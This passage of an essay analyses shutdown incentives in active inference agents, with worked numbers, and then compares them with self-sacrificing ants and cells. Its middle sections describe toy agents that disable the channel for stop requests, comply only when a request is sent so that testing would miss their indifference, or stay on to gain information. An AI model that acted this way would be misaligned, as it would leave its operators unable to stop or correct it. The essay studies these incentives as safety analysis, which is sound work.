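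An active inference agent that counts no rewards after its end is on the negative side of this divide, because its rewards are log preferences, which are at most zero when outcomes are discrete. The designer can't fix this by adding a constant to every reward, because the preferences must sum to 1 and rescaling them removes the constant. The alternative, which Martin and colleagues also mention, is to represent death as a state with an explicit value. A row for "off" in the preferences does this.

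Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reward range could serve as a safety device. An agent built to seek death would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. It also wouldn't be shutdownable in the sense operators want, since it would stop without being asked.

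They also have a result about agents that must learn what their environment is like. An agent can't observe its own death, so each danger that AIXI survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the course of action it actually takes tends to zero, however dangerous that course is. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. An active inference agent that learned only from its own experience might similarly come to treat "off" as something that never happens. Its preferences about being off would then have little effect on its plans.

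It is disputed whether the shortfall in AIXI's probabilities has to mean death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that we could just as naturally treat it as ignorance about what comes next. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is an even chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2, then 1/4, and so on. If an ending means death with no further reward, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3.

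If an ending instead means that what follows is unknown, a pessimistic agent assumes the worst possible continuation. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation keeps giving reward. By the same calculation, always taking the risk is now worth 4/3, and the agent should take it. Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI so that a designer can assign a utility to each history that ends, just as the designer of an active inference agent can specify a preference for "off".

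### Death as zero variety

Counting nothing after the end has the opposite effect under the maximum occupancy principle, which *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) sets out. An agent that follows this principle has no rewards or preferences. It tries to make its future actions and states as varied as possible, as measured by their entropy. A dead agent can only "stay" forever, so its future has zero entropy. That is the lowest possible value when actions and states are discrete, so the agent avoids death even though it has no preference for life.

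Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared the two kinds of agent on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. The agents lost a unit of energy at each step, gained 15 from a meal and died when they ran out. For the occupancy agent, death had a value of zero. The active inference agent preferred all states equally except having no energy, to which it gave a low preference. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that in active inference, the value assigned to death governs the agent's trade-off between exploring and playing safe.

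Raising the inverse temperature from 0.5 to 10 made the active inference agent live longer but explore less, and the entropy of the positions it visited fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats. At 0.8, the two agents had comparable lifespans, but the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent. Both agents behaved as if they valued survival because the programmers had given death a low preference in one and a value of zero in the other.

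Kiefer objects to the value of zero given to death. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its environment breaks down and its matter disperses, so the combined system ends with higher entropy. An agent that simply maximised entropy should therefore find death attractive. Kiefer concludes that occupancy agents avoid death only because the modeller has already divided the world into the agent's actions and everything else, which in effect assumes a "sense of self". On this view, both occupancy agents and active inference agents have a constraint that keeps them alive, but it is explicit only in active inference.

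A defender of the occupancy principle could reply that the experiments mostly count only the entropy of actions, and a corpse has no actions however widely its molecules spread. That is true, but it supports Kiefer's case, because we can only say that a corpse has no actions if we have already decided which events would count as its actions. That decision relies on the boundary that Kiefer says the modeller assumes.

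Kiefer's argument is about where the boundary between agent and world lies, and Martin and colleagues' result is about the sign of the rewards. Both make it hard to infer a will to live, or a wish to die, directly from an agent's objective. With its preference for working fixed at 0.9, the three-step agent stopped or carried on depending on whether its programmer counted the steps after the end.

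### Preferences as target frequencies

Giving "off" an explicit preference avoids the problem of uncounted steps but creates another. Risk is lowest when the distribution of outcomes the agent predicts matches the distribution it prefers. If the preference for "off" is 0.1, the agent can match it exactly with a plan that has a 10% chance of being off.

Suppose one plan keeps the agent working for certain and another carries a 10% chance that it is switched off at the start and stays off. The certain plan's predicted outcomes diverge from the agent's preferences by 0.316 nats over the three steps, as before. The gamble's divergence is zero, because at every step the agent predicts a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of being off, which is what it prefers. The odds that the agent chooses the gamble are therefore 1.37 to 1.

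The same thing happens after a stop request, when the preference for "off" is 0.9. A plan that leaves a 10% chance of ignoring the request scores better than one that is certain to comply.

The second form of expected free energy shows the source of the problem more clearly. By expected utility alone, the gamble before the request carries a penalty of 0.975 nats, and the agent would prefer to go on working. But the agent also gets credit for information, because it doesn't yet know whether the gamble will leave it working or off and expects to find out. This credit is exactly 0.975 nats, which cancels the penalty. Part of the credit is for observing that the agent is off, but an agent that is off observes nothing, so a designer could reasonably refuse to count that part.

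Da Costa and colleagues describe active inference agents as risk-averse, meaning that they avoid choices that could bring a large loss even when the expected payoff is neutral. They see this as an advantage in applications such as robot-assisted surgery. The three-step agent shows that the description doesn't hold in general. Whether the agent avoids a bad outcome depends on how small a preference the designer assigns to that outcome, and a preference of 0.1 for being off isn't small enough to make the agent completely avoid it.

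Torresan and colleagues found a related effect in their grid. Agents without step-by-step goals gave good risk scores to some plans that failed to reach the goal, because the agents had rarely tried those plans and hadn't learned where they led. A vague prediction spreads probability over many squares, including the preferred one, so it is closer to the preferences than a confident prediction of some other square. A good plan can therefore score worse than a poorly learned one on the steps before it reaches the goal, when the agent confidently predicts other squares.

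Suppose the three-step agent considers an untried plan equally likely to leave it working or off at every step. The risk is then 1.532 nats, and the odds against the plan are only 3.4 to 1, compared with 27 to 1 by expected utility alone. An agent could therefore try a plan that might switch it off, mainly because it doesn't know what would happen.

Hardening the preferences to 0.999 and 0.001 reduces the target frequency of being off from one step in ten to one in a thousand. But Torresan and colleagues recommend softer preferences to limit the undeserved credit that vague plans receive when there are no step-by-step goals. A designer may not be able to follow both pieces of advice.

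### Preventing the request

So far the agent could only respond to a request. Suppose it can also prevent one, for example by disabling the channel through which its operators would send it. To keep the arithmetic simple, prevention is free and certain to work, and without it a request will arrive before the first step. The agent then has four plans:

| Plan | Preference for the outcome at each step | Cost over three steps |
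|---|---|---|
| Let the request arrive and comply | 0.9 (off, after a request) | 0.316 nats |
| Let the request arrive and carry on | 0.1 (working, after a request) | 6.908 nats |
| Prevent the request and carry on | 0.9 (working, no request) | 0.316 nats |
| Prevent the request and stop anyway | 0.1 (off, no request) | 6.908 nats |

Preventing the request and complying with it both score 0.316 nats. Reversing the preferences gives the agent a strong reason to obey a request once it arrives, but no reason to let it arrive. An operator who tested the agent only by sending requests would see it comply almost every time and might never discover this indifference.

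A small change in the agent's preferences also breaks the tie. If the designers set its preference for "off" after a request slightly higher, at 0.95, the penalty for complying is 0.154 nats. The odds are then 1.18 to 1 in favour of letting the request come, and an agent that could provoke requests would have a reason to do so. If they set the preference at 0.8, the odds are 1.42 to 1 in favour of preventing the request.

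The number of available plans can also break the tie. The agents that Torresan and colleagues built add up the probabilities of all the plans that recommend a given next action and take the action with the highest total. Several of these agents reached the goal this way even though their single most probable plan would have failed. But suppose an agent has five plans for preventing a request, all beginning with the same action, and one plan for waiting for the request and complying. Each of the six plans scores 0.316 nats, so the first step towards prevention is five times as probable as waiting.

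*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares several definitions of what designers should aim for. One, which it attributes to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is that an agent should shut down when someone presses the button and should not try to prevent or cause the press. The three-step agent meets the first condition almost perfectly but has no stable reason to meet the second. The paper's own definition drops the ban on causing the press, since it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. By that standard, a preference of 0.95 for complying might be acceptable, but 0.8 would still be a fault.

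### Information and other reasons to stay on

In practice, an agent that stays on usually learns something, and one that is off doesn't. Suppose each step of working brings 0.2 nats of information. Preventing the request and carrying on now has an expected free energy of 0.316 − 0.6 = −0.284 nats, while complying still has 0.316. The two options are no longer tied, and the agent favours prevention at odds of about 1.8 to 1. Designers could counter this preference, perhaps by adding a penalty for interference or by making the agent weigh its operators' expected free energy along with its own.

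Curiosity on this scale makes little difference once the request has arrived. Ignoring the request carries a penalty of 6.308 nats, so the odds still favour complying by 400 to 1. The agent would be indifferent between obeying and ignoring the request only if each step brought 2.2 nats of information. A mildly curious agent could therefore be very likely to comply with a shutdown request and still prefer not to receive one.

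If the agent keeps learning at the same rate, the advantage of prevention grows with the horizon, reaching 7.4 to 1 over ten steps and about 400 to 1 over thirty. Once the agent has nothing left to learn, further steps don't increase the advantage.

Information is only one reason for an agent to stay on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) summarises the usual argument that an agent can't achieve most goals after it has shut down, so staying on is useful for a wide range of goals even if the agent doesn't value it for its own sake. We can reproduce this in the example by removing "off" from the preferences. Suppose the agent has a preference of 0.9 for a parcel being delivered and 0.1 for it not being delivered. If the agent can deliver the parcel before the first step is over, doing so has an expected free energy of 0.316 nats, while stopping before delivery has one of 6.908.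 The odds against stopping are 729 to 1, the same as when the agent preferred working.

Once it has delivered the parcel, however, the parcel stays delivered whether the agent is on or off, so the agent has no further reason to stay on. The instrumental reason is strongest for goals that need constant attention, such as keeping a building warm.

Active inference can arguably be treated as a formal version of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. An active inference agent chooses plans that minimise expected free energy over some future period. The theory doesn't fix the length of this period, but the agent's whole lifetime is a natural choice, and for an AI system that could be indefinite. The total expected free energy may then have no finite value. The agent can still reduce its expected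 free energy by learning to plan more accurately and further ahead, and by getting better at carrying out its plans. These abilities are useful whatever its preferences are, and it can use them only while it is switched on.

More speculatively, an advanced agent might come to believe that it is, by nature, a minimiser of free energy. It might then prioritise remaining one over the preferences its designers wrote.

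Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He treats agency as a balance between curiosity and empowerment, which is the amount of control an agent has over its future observations. He assigns each of six standard instrumental goals to one or both of these drives. Self-preservation comes under both, and acquiring resources comes under empowerment. Kapelko calls this empirical support, but it shows only that the goals can be classified this way, not that an active inference agent would pursue them. He also admits that his definition of agency rests on rather weak formal grounds.

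The case for convergence is strongest if the horizon is long, the agent keeps learning and its preferences concern something that only it can bring about. Designers control some of these conditions. The three-step agent gains nothing from being on at the fourth step, because its model doesn't extend that far. An agent may also come to believe that it minimises free energy without acquiring a preference for continuing to do so. If the free-energy principle is read as a description, that belief would be true of the agent until it stopped.

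An agent may delay shutting down even when shutdown is all that people want from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a case in which the human's ultimate goal is for the agent to shut down, so steps towards shutdown are useful. If the agent treats these steps as rewarding in themselves, it may have an incentive to stay on indefinitely and keep collecting the reward. In an active inference model, this could happen if the designers gave preferences of 0.45 to "off", 0.45 to "preparing to stop" and 0.1 to "working". Preparing for all three steps would satisfy these preferences exactly as well as stopping at once, and gaining 0.2 nats of information a step would again make staying on about 1.8 times as probable as stopping. Goal shaping would prevent this if the designers gave "preparing to stop" a high preference at the first step only.

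## Cells and insects that die for a larger system

A designer can make an active inference agent prefer being off by changing a few numbers. Some cells and insects bring about their own deaths without a designer, and only in particular circumstances. Advocates of the free-energy principle can explain this by higher-scale self-evidencing, the idea that a part's self-sacrifice raises the evidence for a larger system to which it belongs. This explanation may be too easy to give, so it matters exactly what the dying cells and insects do.

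### Deaths that cells and insects bring about

In programmed cell death, a cell takes itself apart with its own enzymes. A human embryo's fingers separate because the cells between them die this way, and adult bodies lose many damaged and infected cells by the same process. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, lists programmed cell death among the features that already existed in ancient single-celled life, so it began before there were bodies to benefit from it.

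Exploding ants, which live in Southeast Asia, burst when they meet an intruder. Laciny, Zettel and colleagues (2018) described one species in *Colobopsis explodens sp. n., model species for studies on “exploding ants”* after watching it at several nests in the rainforest of Brunei. Its smaller workers have greatly enlarged jaw glands that extend into the abdomen. Under threat, a worker contracts its abdomen until the body wall tears, releasing a sticky, irritating yellow liquid that can kill or repel the enemy.

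Suicidal defence has evolved several times among the workers of social insects, according to *Appetite for self-destruction*, a paper about stingless bees that die biting intruders. A honey bee's sting, for instance, tears out of the bee's body and keeps pulsating long afterwards.

In the invasive garden ant *Lasius neglectus*, some pupae, which are young ants developing inside cocoons, prompt their nestmates to kill them. If the fungus *Metarhizium* fatally infects a pupa, adult workers pull the pupa out of its cocoon, bite it and disinfect it, which stops the fungus before it can spread. Dying adults often leave the nest, but a pupa can't. Biologists already knew that workers find sick pupae by smell, but not whether the smell was a by-product of the illness or a signal.

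Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, found a way to distinguish a signal from a by-product of infection. They rolled some pupae in fungal spores and others in a harmless liquid. Three days later they put each pupa in a dish, either alone or with two adult workers. A by-product should appear in all infected pupae, even those kept alone, whereas a signal that harms the pupa is worth producing only if workers are there to receive it.

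Ants rub their odours off on one another, and the workers could have contaminated the pupae, so Dawson and colleagues had fed the workers sugar containing a heavy form of carbon for three weeks. They could then calculate how much of each chemical on a pupa had come from the workers, and subtract it.

In an analysis of 323 worker pupae, two waxy chemicals on the body surface increased only in pupae that were infected and had workers with them. Infection raised the activity of three immune genes whether or not workers were present, so the change in odour was not just a side effect of the immune response.

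The researchers then coated healthy pupae with an extract from signalling pupae. Workers took these out of their cocoons more often than healthy pupae coated with an extract from non-signalling ones. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance for worker pupae (one-sided p = 0.0496) and was clearer for pupae that would become queens (p = 0.0145). The experiment measured removal from the cocoon, which is the first step in destroying a pupa, though a press release, Nature Asia's *Sick ants signal to be sacrificed to protect the colony* (2025), reports that the adults destroyed the healthy pupae.

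Infected queen pupae didn't signal, although Dawson and colleagues gave them about ten times the dose of spores. Their infections peaked and then fell to little more than a third of the peak, while those of worker pupae kept growing. Dawson and colleagues conclude that a pupa signals when its immune system is failing to overcome the infection, and they expect a queen pupa in that position to signal too. Their conclusion is plausible but rests mainly on the comparison between queens and workers. Among infected worker pupae, the amount of fungus didn't predict the amount of either chemical.

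### Boundaries inside boundaries

Kirchhoff and colleagues describe living things as Markov blankets made of Markov blankets. Each cell in an organ has its own boundary, and Hesp, Ramstead and colleagues, in *A Multi-scale View of the Emergent Complexity of Life*, point out that the cells on the organ's surface can together form the organ's boundary. Organs make up an animal in a similar way. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) suggests that a colony of animals could have a boundary too. In an ant colony, the workers that patrol outside the nest would presumably be a large part of that boundary, since intruders and the queen affect each other mostly through them.

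If a colony does have a boundary, higher-scale self-evidencing works roughly like this:

1. The colony has characteristic conditions, such as a living queen, healthy brood and no intruders. It persists by returning to them, so we can describe it as gathering evidence for its own existence.
2. An intruder or an infection moves the colony away from these conditions.
3. A worker bursts, or a sick pupa signals and its nestmates destroy it.
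4. The colony returns to its characteristic conditions. The dead ant no longer gathers evidence for its own existence, but the evidence for the colony has gone up.

A colony can survive the death of a worker because it is larger than its parts and changes more slowly. Friston and colleagues hold that much of the self-evidencing at one scale disappears into fast, random fluctuations at the scale above. For a colony tracked from month to month, one worker's death is such a fluctuation. Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018), in *Answering Schrödinger's question*, write that every level depends for its existence on every other level. This is true of workers in general, because a colony would end without them, but it can do without any particular worker.

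Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that a body can break down as part of a longer process of self-evidencing. Following the philosopher Andy Clark, they treat the whole life cycle from caterpillar to butterfly as gathering evidence for itself, even though most of the caterpillar's body turns into undifferentiated cells inside the chrysalis. The exploding ant is a harder case because it has no later stage, so whatever persists must be something other than that ant.

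Sacrifice is hard to reconcile with Hesp and colleagues' claim that what is good locally is good globally. They infer this from the fact that the free energy of a whole is the sum of the free energies of its parts. Suppose that 1,000 workers detect an intruder, and that each has a free energy of 2.303 nats for as long as the alarm lasts, for a total of 2,303. If one worker flees and its free energy falls to 0.105 nats, the total barely changes, at about 2,300. If the worker instead bursts and drives the intruder away, the other 999 workers each fall to 0.105 nats, for a total of about 105. Even with 20 nats added for the dying worker's last moments, the colony's total is about 125.

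If a colony's free energy is the sum of its workers' free energies, a worker that lowers its own also lowers the total, provided that no other worker's rises. But the action that lowers the total most can still badly harm the worker that performs it.

According to *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020), the interests of part and whole can agree if units share a generative model, because the free-energy minimum for each cell then coincides with the minimum for the group. The paper applies this to cells finding their places in a growing body, a process modellers have simulated. For a bursting ant, though, the interests would agree only if the ant's own model already favoured repelling the intruder over staying intact, and we would still need to explain how the ant came to have such a model.

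### How selection could produce a fatal preference

The usual explanation for these deaths is evolution. Ramstead and colleagues describe natural selection as Bayesian model selection, a statistical procedure for choosing between models by how well each accounts for the data. While an animal's brain revises its beliefs within seconds, selection works over generations and changes which models animals are born with.

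Kirchhoff and colleagues illustrate this with a creature that can't swim and comes to a river. If it has no expectations about water, going in would be informative, so it may go in and drown. After a few generations of natural selection, other members of its species inherit the prior belief that creatures like them aren't found in water, so they stay away from the bank.

The comparison with Bayesian inference is exact in simple cases. If a share *p(m)* of a population has inherited the model *m*, and its bearers leave *w(m)* offspring each on average, the share in the next generation is

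$$p'(m) = \frac{p(m)\,w(m)}{\sum_k p(k)\,w(k)}$$

This is also Bayes' rule if we read *p(m)* as the prior probability of a hypothesis and *w(m)* as the probability of the data under that hypothesis.

Suppose that 10% of ant colonies have workers that burst when an intruder comes close, and that these colonies leave 1.2 times as many daughter colonies as the others. Their share rises to 11.8% after one generation and 81% after twenty. A scientist who started with 10% confidence in a hypothesis and made twenty independent observations, each favouring it by 1.2 to 1, would also become 81% confident. *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (2024) derives natural selection as a form of Bayesian model selection much more generally, and notes that no individual has to know the distributions involved.

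Inherited models can include preferences. Hesp and colleagues give the example of disgust at rotten eggs, which people feel even if they have never had hydrogen sulfide poisoning. An ant might similarly inherit a preference of 0.9 for a stuck intruder and 0.1 for a free one. If the ant predicts that bursting will leave the intruder stuck and running away will leave it free, the expected free energy is 0.105 nats for bursting and 2.303 nats for running away, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of bursting.

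The ant's model doesn't need to include its own death. If it did, the ant would still be more likely to burst than to run, as long as the prospect of dying added less than 2.197 nats to the score.

An ant can't learn to burst from experience, because bursting kills it. It also can't pass the preference on to its young, because workers typically have none. The genes for bursting spread through the queen and her reproductive offspring, which carry the genes without bursting and do better if the workers burst at the right moment.

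This account's link between *w(m)* and model evidence is questionable, because *w(m)* counts offspring, whereas model evidence measures how well a model fits observations. Hesp and colleagues connect the two by proposing that free energy tracks fitness, and they restrict the comparison to similar creatures in similar niches. But an ant that predicted its surroundings perfectly and ran away from every intruder would be an excellent model by the usual statistical standard, and selection might still remove its kind.

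### What kin selection already explains

Biologists have explained such deaths without the free-energy principle since the 1960s. In kin selection, a gene spreads because of what its bearer does for relatives, who are likely to carry copies of the same gene. William Hamilton, who worked out the theory, gave a condition for when selection favours helping:

$$rB > C$$

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number of extra offspring its relatives have as a result, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Full sisters have a relatedness of 0.75 in ants, compared with 0.5 in humans, because a male ant has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter.

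In a made-up example, if nobody destroys an infected pupa, the infection will spread and the pupa's full sisters will have 10 fewer offspring, even after allowing for any work the pupa might have done. The benefit of signalling is therefore 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. A worker pupa would have had no offspring anyway, so *C* is 0 and selection favours the signal. A queen pupa that would have 100 offspring if it recovered, and has an 80% chance of recovering, would give up 80, so it shouldn't signal. If its chance of recovery were only 5%, it would give up 5, which is less than 7.5, so it should signal.

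Dawson and colleagues found these results in workers and predict them for queens. They expected altruistic signalling to evolve when relatedness is high and the sick individual has little reproductive future, and sterile workers meet both conditions. Their ants came from supercolonies with multiple queens, where nestmates need not be full sisters. If the pupa and its beneficiaries had the same mother but different fathers, their relatedness would be 0.25 and the benefit would fall to 2.5. Then even the queen pupa with little hope of recovery should not signal, but the worker pupa still should, because it has no future reproduction to lose.

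I have used the rule to compare dying with doing nothing, but there may be other options. *Appetite for self-destruction* gives a more careful condition, that selection favours suicidal defence if it increases a worker's inclusive fitness more than non-suicidal defence does. Selection therefore shouldn't favour bursting in an ant that could repel an intruder just as well by biting.

Kin selection can also explain programmed cell death. The cells of one body are almost genetically identical, so their relatedness is close to 1, and most leave no descendants that outlive the body. Single-celled organisms often live among their own clones, which may be why some evolved programmed death before multicellular bodies existed.

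It isn't obvious what higher-scale self-evidencing adds to this, since it gives no threshold corresponding to Hamilton's rule. If the queen pupae had signalled, we could have described their deaths as evidence for the colony just as readily as the workers' deaths. Ramstead and colleagues concede more generally that the free-energy principle puts only modest constraints on what counts as living, and that it needs a separate evolutionary account of why a species has its particular traits. Hesp and colleagues include kin selection in their account rather than offering a rival to it.

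Active inference might contribute more at the level of the individual. Hamilton's rule doesn't explain how a pupa detects that it is losing to the fungus, or that workers are nearby. A biologist could build an active inference model in which the pupa infers both from uncertain cues, and use it to predict how strongly a pupa would signal when there is little sign of workers nearby. That prediction would be useful to test. But this model of a pupa wouldn't have to include the colony as an agent with its own evidence.

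### A self that can grow and shrink

Levin instead asks how large the part's "self" is. He defines a self by the goals a system can pursue. Its boundary encloses the events, in space and time, that the system can measure and try to influence. A tick has a small boundary because it senses only what is next to it and remembers little. A dog's is larger, though Levin doubts a dog can care about what will happen in two weeks. A person's is larger still, because a person can worry about the fate of the sun.

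Cells in a body exchange electrical signals, partly through channels called gap junctions that connect neighbouring cells. Levin argues that this communication lets them pursue goals on a scale far larger than a single cell. When experimenters put a tadpole's facial organs in abnormal positions, the organs move along unusual paths until they form a largely normal frog's face. Cells also maintain organs for decades, often much longer than a single cell lives.

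On this view, a cell becomes cancerous when the self it defends shrinks. A cell that loses contact with its neighbours treats the rest of the body as its environment, and it multiplies and moves to wherever conditions are best. Its time horizon also shrinks, since a tumour can kill the body, and therefore itself, within a year. Levin stresses that normal cells are "equally selfish" but defend a bigger self.

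If this is right, an infected cell that destroys itself is protecting its self, because that self is the whole body. Kiefer's claim that agency isn't bound to a narrow self suggests the same conclusion.

The best evidence for Levin's view comes from experiments on tadpoles. Researchers made normal pigment cells behave like a spreading cancer by changing the voltage of a particular group of cells, without any genetic damage. In other experiments, they changed cells' voltage to prevent tumours that human cancer genes would normally have caused. These results support Levin's prediction that communication between cells affects whether they act as parts of a body. They don't show that a normal cell has a body-sized self, because the electrical signals might simply switch growth and movement on and off. The experiments also didn't study cells that kill themselves.

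The idea also risks being true by definition. If a cell's self is whatever the cell works to maintain, no cell could sacrifice itself. Levin partly avoids this by tying the self's boundary to the flow of information between cells, which biologists can measure separately from what the cells do later. He also accepts that selves exist at several levels and can have conflicting goals. A cell can therefore belong to a body-sized self and still have a smaller self of its own that it can lose.

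### Whether any death could count

Almost every death benefits some other system. When an owl eats a mouse, the meal helps keep the owl in its characteristic condition, so we could describe the death as evidence for the owl, or for the forest. If workers destroy a sick pupa, its death helps the colony persist. Otherwise, the fungus eventually kills the pupa, and its death helps the fungus persist, because a single dead ant can produce up to 12 million spores. We could call either death higher-scale self-evidencing, so the label alone can't explain why the pupa signals.

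The larger system has no obvious upper limit on its size either. *Resurrecting Gaia* applies the free-energy principle to the whole planet, treating living things and the non-living processes around them as one interacting system. At that scale, almost any death would contribute something to the larger system.

Kirchhoff and colleagues answer this sort of objection by holding that we can talk meaningfully of a larger Markov blanket only if the behaviour of the whole feeds back on the parts, and the whole system minimises free energy as a result. This suggests two tests for a larger system that supposedly benefits from a death. We should be able to identify its boundary, and it should have a mechanism for shaping its parts.

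The second test must also require that the mechanism favour the death itself. Owls shape mice over many generations by eating the ones that are easiest to catch, but the result is mice that avoid owls. An ant colony seems to pass this stricter test. Selection favours colonies whose workers burst or signal at the right time, and the presence of workers directly changes what a sick pupa does. The fungus strongly affects the pupa's body, but there is no reason to think that ants evolved their signal to help the fungus, because the signal works against it.

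The boundary is more of a problem. Ants have something like one, since nestmates share a colony odour that they spread by grooming and sharing food. Laciny and colleagues also counted the workers entering and leaving one nest at different times over about two weeks, and the two numbers were always almost equal. They suggest that the colony tends to keep a constant number of ants inside. That would be a characteristic condition of the colony, but the numbers would also match if each ant simply went out and came home.

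Neither observation shows that a colony has a Markov blanket in the strict sense, which requires the inside and outside to be statistically independent once we know the state of the boundary. Even very simple systems can fail this test. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) applies it to simulated chemical spots that grow and divide. The spots have a blanket in the loose sense, because they keep a clear boundary while exchanging material with their surroundings. But knowing either the flow across the boundary or the chemical concentration there did not make the inside and outside independent. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from two standard models of systems that, like all living things, are away from equilibrium.

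Defenders of the theory reply that the early work concentrated on fixed boundaries. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents a method for finding moving boundaries, which is meant to handle former counterexamples such as flames and organisms. The method might suit ants, whose patrols keep moving, but none of these works tests a colony.

How much this matters depends on whether we treat a Markov blanket as a tool for analysing a system or as a real boundary in the world, a distinction drawn by Bruineberg and colleagues. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts their warning against conflating the two, but argues that there is a continuum between them. If a blanket is only a tool, a modeller can reasonably draw one around an owl and a mouse together, but that boundary has no bearing on why the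 mouse died.

The reply therefore works, but it relies mostly on natural selection rather than the free-energy principle. The colony differs from the forest in having a history of selection that favoured these deaths. An account of that history is more or less the explanation from kin selection, and adding that the colony gathers evidence for itself redescribes the outcome.

### Benefit to the whole and motive in the part

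Even if an ant colony passes both tests, it doesn't follow that the ant dies for the colony in the way a soldier might die for a country. The benefit to the colony explains why ants of this kind exist, but a particular ant acts because of whatever is happening inside it when the intruder arrives.

A cell undergoing programmed death probably has no motive. Its enzymes take it apart under certain chemical conditions. Modellers can describe the cell as if it expected the body to survive, but it need not represent a body at all. Friston points out in *The Physics of ‘As If’* that such "as if" phrases are abundant in the founding papers.

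The ant's case is less clear. It may have a preference about intruders but not know that bursting is fatal, as in the calculation above, or it may burst by reflex. If an experiment gave the ant a harmless way to trap the intruder and the ant reliably chose it, that would suggest that it prefers a trapped intruder and doesn't seek death for its own sake. If it burst more readily when brood was nearby, that would suggest that it responds to what is at stake for the colony, though it might still be following a rule that selection had tuned to the colony's needs.

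The pupa comes closest to an agent that lets others end it, but it also prompts them to do so. This would be a fault under the standard for shutdownable machines, which rules out hastening the request. The signal is at least selective, because neither healthy pupae nor sick pupae that are alone produce it. The pupa's failure to fight back reveals little, since a pupa in a cocoon can hardly move. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* mentions a different kind of case, in which organisms put social values or long-term commitments ahead of their own preservation. People who do this can at least describe their reasons.

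Cancer shows that a benefit to the body isn't enough to make a cell die. The body would benefit if all its cancer cells died, but they often survive because their machinery for programmed death no longer works. Similarly, a machine's operators may have excellent reasons to switch it off, but those reasons will affect what the machine does only if its designers or its training have made it respond to them.

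## Simulations of parts that form a larger agent

Several research groups have simulated cells, birds or other simple agents that combine into something larger. We can read the rule that each simulated part follows because a programmer wrote it, whereas we can only guess what happens inside an ant before it bursts. In each simulation, we can check whether any part gives itself up, whether it chooses to, and whether the free energy of the larger thing influences that choice.

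### Body cells that can't reproduce

Fields and Levin (2019), in *Somatic multicellularity as a satisficing solution to the prediction-error minimization problem*, ask why a cell that could reproduce freely would spend resources on sterile offspring. They suggest that sterile offspring make a good shield, since they don't compete with their parent and are the most predictable neighbours it could have. The argument starts from a formula for how much a population grows in each cycle of cell division:

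$$r = (1+\alpha a)(1-\beta b)$$

Here *a* is the supply of resources, α is how efficiently cells turn resources into offspring, *b* is the lethality of the environment and β is how exposed the cells are to it. All four lie between 0 and 1. The population survives only if *r* is at least 1, which requires

$$\beta b \le \frac{\alpha a}{1+\alpha a}$$

Fully exposed cells with ideal resources therefore die out once the environment kills more than half of them per cycle. With half those resources, they die out once it kills more than a third per cycle.

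Now suppose that some cells give up half their efficiency in exchange for complete protection. They multiply by 1.5 per cycle however lethal the environment is. Exposed cells multiply by 2 in a harmless environment, by 1.5 when lethality is 25%, and by less when it is higher, so shielding is the better strategy above 25%. Fields and Levin call this switch a phase transition, like water freezing. In the formula, though, growth changes smoothly with lethality, and the only abrupt change is in which strategy grows faster.

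They also built a simulation on a grid of 30 by 60 sites, with lethality rising from 0% at one end to 100% at the other. They scattered stem cells, which can reproduce, over 5% of the sites and ran the simulation for 120 division cycles. In some runs, stem cells could also produce sterile body cells, which protected their neighbours.

| Protection given by body cells | Body cells' own resistance to lethality | Resources | Chance that an offspring is a body cell | Where stem cells could spread |
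|---|---|---|---|---|
| No body cells | – | 1.0 | – | Only where lethality was below 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.8 | 50% | Mainly small colonies at 50–75% lethality |
| 100% | 20% | 0.8 | 50% | Larger colonies, even at 75–100% |
| 100% | 50% | 1.0 | 25% | The whole grid |

Several settings differ between these runs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one. But when Fields and Levin varied only the protection, stem cells and their shields occupied more of the lethal half of the grid as protection increased.

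The body cells can't reproduce, and many die while shielding a stem cell, but they choose neither. When a stem cell divides, the program compares a random number with a fixed probability to determine whether the offspring will be sterile. Fields and Levin accept this picture and call it "imperial". In their account, reproductive cells disable and control their own offspring, and cancer is an escape from that control. This differs from Levin's suggestion that a healthy cell defends a body-sized self. An imperial body cell doesn't need a larger self to keep it from reproducing, because its parent has already made it sterile.

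Fields and Levin use free energy only to interpret the simulation. They equate lethality with the amount of prediction error that kills a cell, so a shielded cell counts as one that predicts its surroundings well, although no cell in the simulation predicts anything. They also hold that the body's work serves the genetic interests of its reproductive cells, and that the whole organism needs no separate fitness. The model is weak support for self-evidencing at a higher scale, because the main beneficiary is another cell and kin selection would explain the same runs equally well.

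### Cells that expect to belong to something

In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) simulated sixteen cells that make predictions. Each cell has to infer whether it is internal, active or sensory. Each type releases its own chemical signal, which fades with distance.

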